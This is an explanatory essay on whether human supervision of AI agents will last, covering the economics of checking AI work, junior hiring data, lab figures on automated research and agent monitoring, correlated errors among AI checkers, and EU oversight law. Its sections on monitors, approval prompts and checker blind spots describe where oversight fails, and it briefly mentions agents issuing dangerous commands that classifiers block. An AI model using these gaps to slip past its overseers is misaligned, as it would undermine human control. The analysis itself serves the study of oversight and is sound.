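High-stakes changes also remain with people. Anthropic recommends that users review changes to important live systems themselves, and said in March that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review there. The care matters, because in Anthropic's own study an ordinary approval prompt stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. Shi and DiFranzo recommend showing the reviewer the exact effect of an action, including which records it would change and whom it would affect, just before it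 becomes hard to reverse. They also propose experiments that vary the timing and content of approval requests, to measure how many errors people catch and how soon they tire of being asked.

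## Will supervision remain human work as AI improves?

People who use Claude Code once approved its commands one by one, and a classifier now does most of the approving. Opinions differ on whether the rest of supervision will also be automated. Some economists expect checking to become the scarcest thing that people contribute to production. A more radical view is that supervision consists of tasks like any other, so machines will take it over too. Organisations, insurers and lawmakers may set the pace of automation, whatever AI can do.

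### Checking as the scarce human input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare two costs for every task (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking). In the simple version of their model,

cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ computing power

cost to check = expert's wage × delay before a mistake shows ÷ expert's experience.

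Computing power here also stands for the knowledge that AI can draw on. The delay before results are known varies enormously between tasks. A programming error can show up in milliseconds, but a bad investment may take years, and whoever approved it is responsible all that time. Experience makes checking easier because an expert can often foresee how something will turn out.

A firm automates a task if AI costs less than a person's wage. It has someone check the result if checking costs less than the firm's budget for it. These two decisions create four zones.

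| | Checking is affordable | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than a person | Safe industrial zone: AI does the work and a person checks it | Runaway risk zone: AI does the work and nobody checks it |
| A person is cheaper than AI | Human artisan zone: a person does work that others can check | Pure tacit zone: a person does work that others can't affordably check |

Suppose the wage is $100, the budget for checking is $50, and a task has a difficulty of 300. With computing power of 2, automating the task costs $150, so a person does it. When computing power reaches 6, automating it costs $50, so the firm automates it. If the delay is 1 and the expert's experience is 4, checking costs $25, which puts the task in the safe zone. If experience fell to 1.5, checking would cost $67, which is over budget, so the firm would keep using the AI without checking its work.

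More computing power makes automation cheaper but doesn't make people faster at checking the results. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect AI to spread into work that is too expensive to check. Firms will use it there anyway, because they keep the savings while other people bear part of the damage.

The amount of bad work that slips through depends on how much work the agents do, how much of it people can check, and how often the unchecked work misses what people wanted. Suppose agents do 1,000 hours of work, people can check 60 percent of it, and 10 percent of the unchecked work is bad. Then 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 40 hours of bad work will look good. A firm that can check more of the work can produce more without letting more bad work through. If it could check 80 percent, it could run agents for 2,000 hours with the same 40 hours of hidden bad work.

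The model may also explain why chatbots, image generators and tools for writing short pieces of code were the first AI products to succeed, since users can check their output in seconds. An expert who can easily judge one agent's output may still be unable to judge the output of a hundred agents running at once.

One of the model's definitions makes its main claim hard to refute. If a machine learns to do a check, as when a programmer replaces a manual inspection with an automatic test, Catalini and colleagues reclassify that check as ordinary automated work. The checking that remains is therefore human by definition, and the model can't establish whether it will employ millions of experts or hardly anyone.

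### Why the arrangement may not last

Catalini and colleagues call the present arrangement, with people in the loop, "dynamically unstable", because automation reduces the supply of checkers while making them more valuable. People gain experience by doing routine work or by practising, and lose it over time. If nothing else changes, experience settles at

(time spent on routine work + time spent on practice) ÷ share of experience lost each year.

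Suppose people spend 30 percent of their time on routine work and 10 percent on practice, and lose 10 percent of their experience a year. Their experience settles at 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 4, as in the earlier example. If AI cuts routine work to 5 percent of their time, their experience falls towards 1.5, and checking eventually becomes too expensive. Catalini and colleagues call this the Missing Junior Loop, because juniors become experts by doing routine work. This problem goes beyond the loss of practice that Bainbridge described, since her operators had once run the plant by hand.

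With these figures, experience declines slowly, taking about 16 years to fall below 2, the point at which checking costs more than the $50 budget. Raising practice from 10 to 15 percent of people's time would prevent this. Catalini and colleagues recommend something similar, with AI providing realistic simulations to practise on. The difficulty is finding someone to pay for this, because an employer used to get useful work from a trainee but gets nothing immediate from a simulation, and the trainee can leave for a competitor afterwards.

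The other weakness is the Codifier's Curse. When a lawyer corrects an AI's contract, the correction is also training data, which makes the next contract cheaper to automate. Experts as a group might do better to withhold their knowledge, but few have unique knowledge, so if one refuses to sell, another will. Each expert therefore does best by selling early, as in a prisoner's dilemma, even if this leaves the group worse off.

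### What hiring shows so far

Catalini and colleagues cite a study of US payroll records by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) as evidence that junior work is disappearing. After late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Lichtinger and Hosseini (2025) compared US companies that had adopted generative AI with companies that hadn't. Junior employment fell at the adopters, mostly because of reduced hiring rather than dismissals.

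AI may not explain all of this, because interest rates rose and a hiring boom in technology ended at about the same time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for firm-wide changes, but a firm that is cutting back might stop hiring juniors first even without AI. In October 2025, Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption across the US labour market as a whole. Both findings can be true, because young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce.

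These studies measure jobs, but the Missing Junior Loop is a claim about skill. Hiring fewer juniors today means fewer experts in ten or twenty years, unless people gain expertise some other way. The hiring data support the first step of this argument, but it is too early for them to show whether experts are becoming worse at checking.

Demand for expert trainers fits the Codifier's Curse only in part. Mercor's growth shows that professionals are selling their knowledge. If this were quickly making them unnecessary, total demand for trainers should eventually fall, and it hasn't. But buyers may be moving from field to field as the experts in each have little left to teach the models, which may be why the linguist could hardly stump the model any more. A better test would compare wages in fields whose experts have sold a lot of training data with wages in similar fields whose experts haven't.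 Even then, wages might fall for a more ordinary reason, such as the fading of the wage premium for new work as more people learn it, which Autor and colleagues found.

### Supervision as a passing stage

The argument that machines will take over supervision starts with cases where they have already replaced or outperformed people. Postal clerks read the addresses that machines couldn't, until the machines could read nearly all of them. Crowd workers labelled text until a model did it better. Testers approved most of the dangerous commands that a classifier blocked. Each time, people had seemed necessary because the machine wasn't yet good enough. A better model could also learn a supervisor's remaining tasks, such as noticing what an agent has assumed.

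Supporters of this view only have to show that AI checks better than a tired person at the same price, which is often a low standard. There is also less to find if AI makes fewer mistakes, as Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking calculation showed when they switched to a newer model.

AI companies are the best place to look for this change because they get new models first and understand them best. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's own research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from general instructions and a person only supervises. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) adds that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work but did none of it with full autonomy.

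The 26 percent figure can support either side. People now only supervise that part of the work, so human supervision has grown very quickly. But that work is also only one step below full autonomy on Anthropic's scale, and its share rose from almost nothing in six months.

Much of the supervision at Anthropic is automated too. In August, according to IT之家, Anthropic's monitoring software covered more than a billion decisions by agents and blocked about one in 47,000 of them before they took effect. Other software examines what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. People review about 50 of these, the ones with the highest priority. If each took an hour to read, this would occupy little more than one full-time employee. Users and researchers also watch their own agents, but a company needs few people for the last stage of monitoring, provided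 the software passes on the right transcripts.

Google reported a larger role for people. AI generated 75 percent of its new code in April 2026, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), but engineers still had to approve that code. In October, Google DeepMind said in its safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that about 88 percent of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute. AI had taken over much more of writing the code than of deciding what it should do.

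Google's remaining 12 percent and Anthropic's 26 percent aren't comparable, because Google's figure covers code changes, while Anthropic's covers all kinds of research and development, including work that people closely supervise.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Google still says it will never give up human oversight completely (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026). That promise sets no minimum, so a company could keep it whether people read 50 transcripts a week or five.

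Outsiders can't easily check any of this. METR, a group that tests AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It published its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic says it plans to have independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor figures like these. These evaluators would themselves be supervisors, and the company wants them partly because the public has no reason to take its word.

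Anthropic's 26 percent figure has another weakness. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated the task was. If both models misjudge the same tasks in the same way, the second won't correct the first.

### Who checks the checker?

How many bad cases two AI checkers miss together depends partly on whether they miss the same ones. If each misses 10 percent of bad cases and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent. If they always miss the same cases, the second adds nothing and together they still miss 10 percent.

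Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the cases in between. When both checkers miss a share p of bad cases and the correlation between their mistakes is ρ,

share that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

The table applies it to the two checkers in the example. The middle rows use correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured, in one of their tests, between models from different families (such as Llama and Qwen) and between models from the same family.

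| Correlation between mistakes | Bad cases that both checkers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% |
| 0.26 (different families) | 3.3% |
| 0.36 (same family) | 4.2% |
| 1 (identical mistakes) | 10.0% |

A second checker is still useful at these correlations, since it removes more than half of the misses. But a company that assumes the two checkers' errors are independent will expect a miss rate of 1 percent and get three or four times that. Choosing a model from another family lowers the rate by only about one percentage point in this example. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, it made no consistent difference to how often two models accepted the same false claim, because the models' individual accuracy mattered more. They tested 15 models whose weights are public, so the exact figures may not hold for the best private ones.

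In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models and also found that models share mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing. Models from the same company shared mistakes more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. So although better models make fewer mistakes, they may be worse at catching each other's. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it gave weaker models too much credit because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

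Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their mistakes was 0.391. Statisticians convert a figure like this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2.

Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes (1 ÷ 0.391). The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent, while nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94 percent of the time.

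The same measure gave 4.0 to 5.8 votes for people, depending on the dataset. That suggests people's mistakes are more varied than the models', which would be a good reason to keep a few people among the checkers. But the comparison favours people, because the answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people. A mistake that most people made would count as the right answer, and some of the models' shared "mistakes" may be reasonable disagreements about ambiguous sentences.

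Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 got the same 17 problems wrong, or 5.2 percent, which is more than twice the rate that correlations between pairs of models predict. No method of voting or choosing between these models' answers could therefore be right on more than 94.8 percent of the problems. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent, and a few errors in the answer key would matter. Still, a company that uses several models as checkers and measures only how often pairs of them fail together will underestimate how often they all do.

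Software can find some of the mistakes that two models share, without help from people. Gorbett and colleagues ask both models about a statement and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. If both models accept both statements, both must have made a mistake. In their illustration, two models accept the false statement in ten of 100 pairs, and in six of those they also accept the true one. Software can find those six but not the other four, where both models are wrong about both statements. Models trained to be consistent make mostly mistakes of this last kind, so the method is least effective on the models that a company would prefer to use as checkers.

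To be a better second checker than another AI, a person has to be accurate as well as different from the first checker. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, requiring a tester's approval as well as the classifier's would have stopped hardly any more of them. Catalini and colleagues are right that AI checking AI can create false confidence, but they assume a large penalty for it instead of measuring one, and they assume no similar penalty for people.

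Given these results, people still have a role in measuring how good the checkers are, because only an outside standard can reveal a mistake that all the models share. That standard can sometimes be an outcome rather than a person's judgment, such as whether a bridge stands up, a test passes or a payment arrives. People are hardest to replace when the standard is what somebody wanted, or when the outcome will be known too late to be useful.

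### Organisations may set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society but think that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials, which take years. They reject the view, which they attribute to many heads of AI companies, that superintelligence will simply remove such obstacles.

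The same argument applies to supervision. A hospital that wants software to report on scans without a radiologist's signature needs an accurate model, but it also has to change its procedures, contracts and insurance, and decide who will answer a patient's complaint. Until then, the radiologist will keep signing, even if the signature no longer improves the diagnosis. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues more fully that concern for safety slows the adoption of AI where mistakes do most harm.

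Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI is as capable at open-ended work as its results on checkable tasks suggest. In their first tests of agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. If this gap remains, people will be needed longest for work that has no clear test of success. Catalini and colleagues predict roughly the same thing for a different reason.

Anthropic's rise from less than 1 percent to 26 percent in half a year is evidence that the transition will not be slow everywhere. But unlike a hospital, Anthropic makes the AI, employs experts in using it, and needs no regulator's permission to let an agent run an experiment.

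Kapoor and colleagues think some obstacles aren't worth keeping. They criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and want institutions to reform. So their view explains why human supervision may continue after it is no longer useful, but doesn't imply that it should.

### Demand that doesn't depend on accuracy

A firm may pay for a supervisor who never catches a mistake. Suppose an insurer charges $12 to cover a decision made by AI alone and $5 if a qualified person has signed it. The signature saves the firm $7, so the firm will buy it if it costs $4.

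Insurance on its own may not sustain this demand for long. An insurer that compares claims will discover whether signed decisions go wrong less often, and if they don't, a competitor can offer the lower rate without requiring a signature. A company can also accept liability for harm caused by an AI system without having a person approve each decision. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to compete on how much risk they can take on, selling AI's work with a promise to pay if it fails. The scarce resources would then be money, good records of past failures, and the expert checkers needed to set the price.

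Legal requirements are more durable. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The supervisor must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

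Critics object that a rule like this can require a human supervisor who adds little. Ben Green, who studied 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, argued in 2022 that people mostly can't do what such policies require. He warned that the policies also make flawed systems look safe and shift blame from the agency that chose the software to the employee who operates it. The experiments on automation bias support his first point. Telling supervisors to be aware of the bias is a weak remedy, because many of the programmers who missed defects were confident that they hadn't missed any.

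The AI Act requires effective oversight, and a separate article requires the people who do it to have the necessary competence, training and authority. Somebody who signs everything unread wouldn't meet that standard. But the Act sets no limit on the share of errors a supervisor may miss, so a company can more easily show that it has appointed and trained a supervisor than that the supervisor catches any errors. Planting known errors and reporting how many the supervisor finds would give regulators a way to measure this.

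Another reason for human oversight is unrelated to error rates. A person refused a job or a loan may want someone who can listen to their side, explain the decision and change it. A more accurate model doesn't meet that demand, and a human supervisor can meet it only with enough time and authority.

Laws can change as evidence accumulates. California once required a human driver in every self-driving test car, but since 2018 it has issued permits for cars without one. The rules that allowed this also required a communication link to a remote operator, so the law still required a human supervisor, though no longer in the car.
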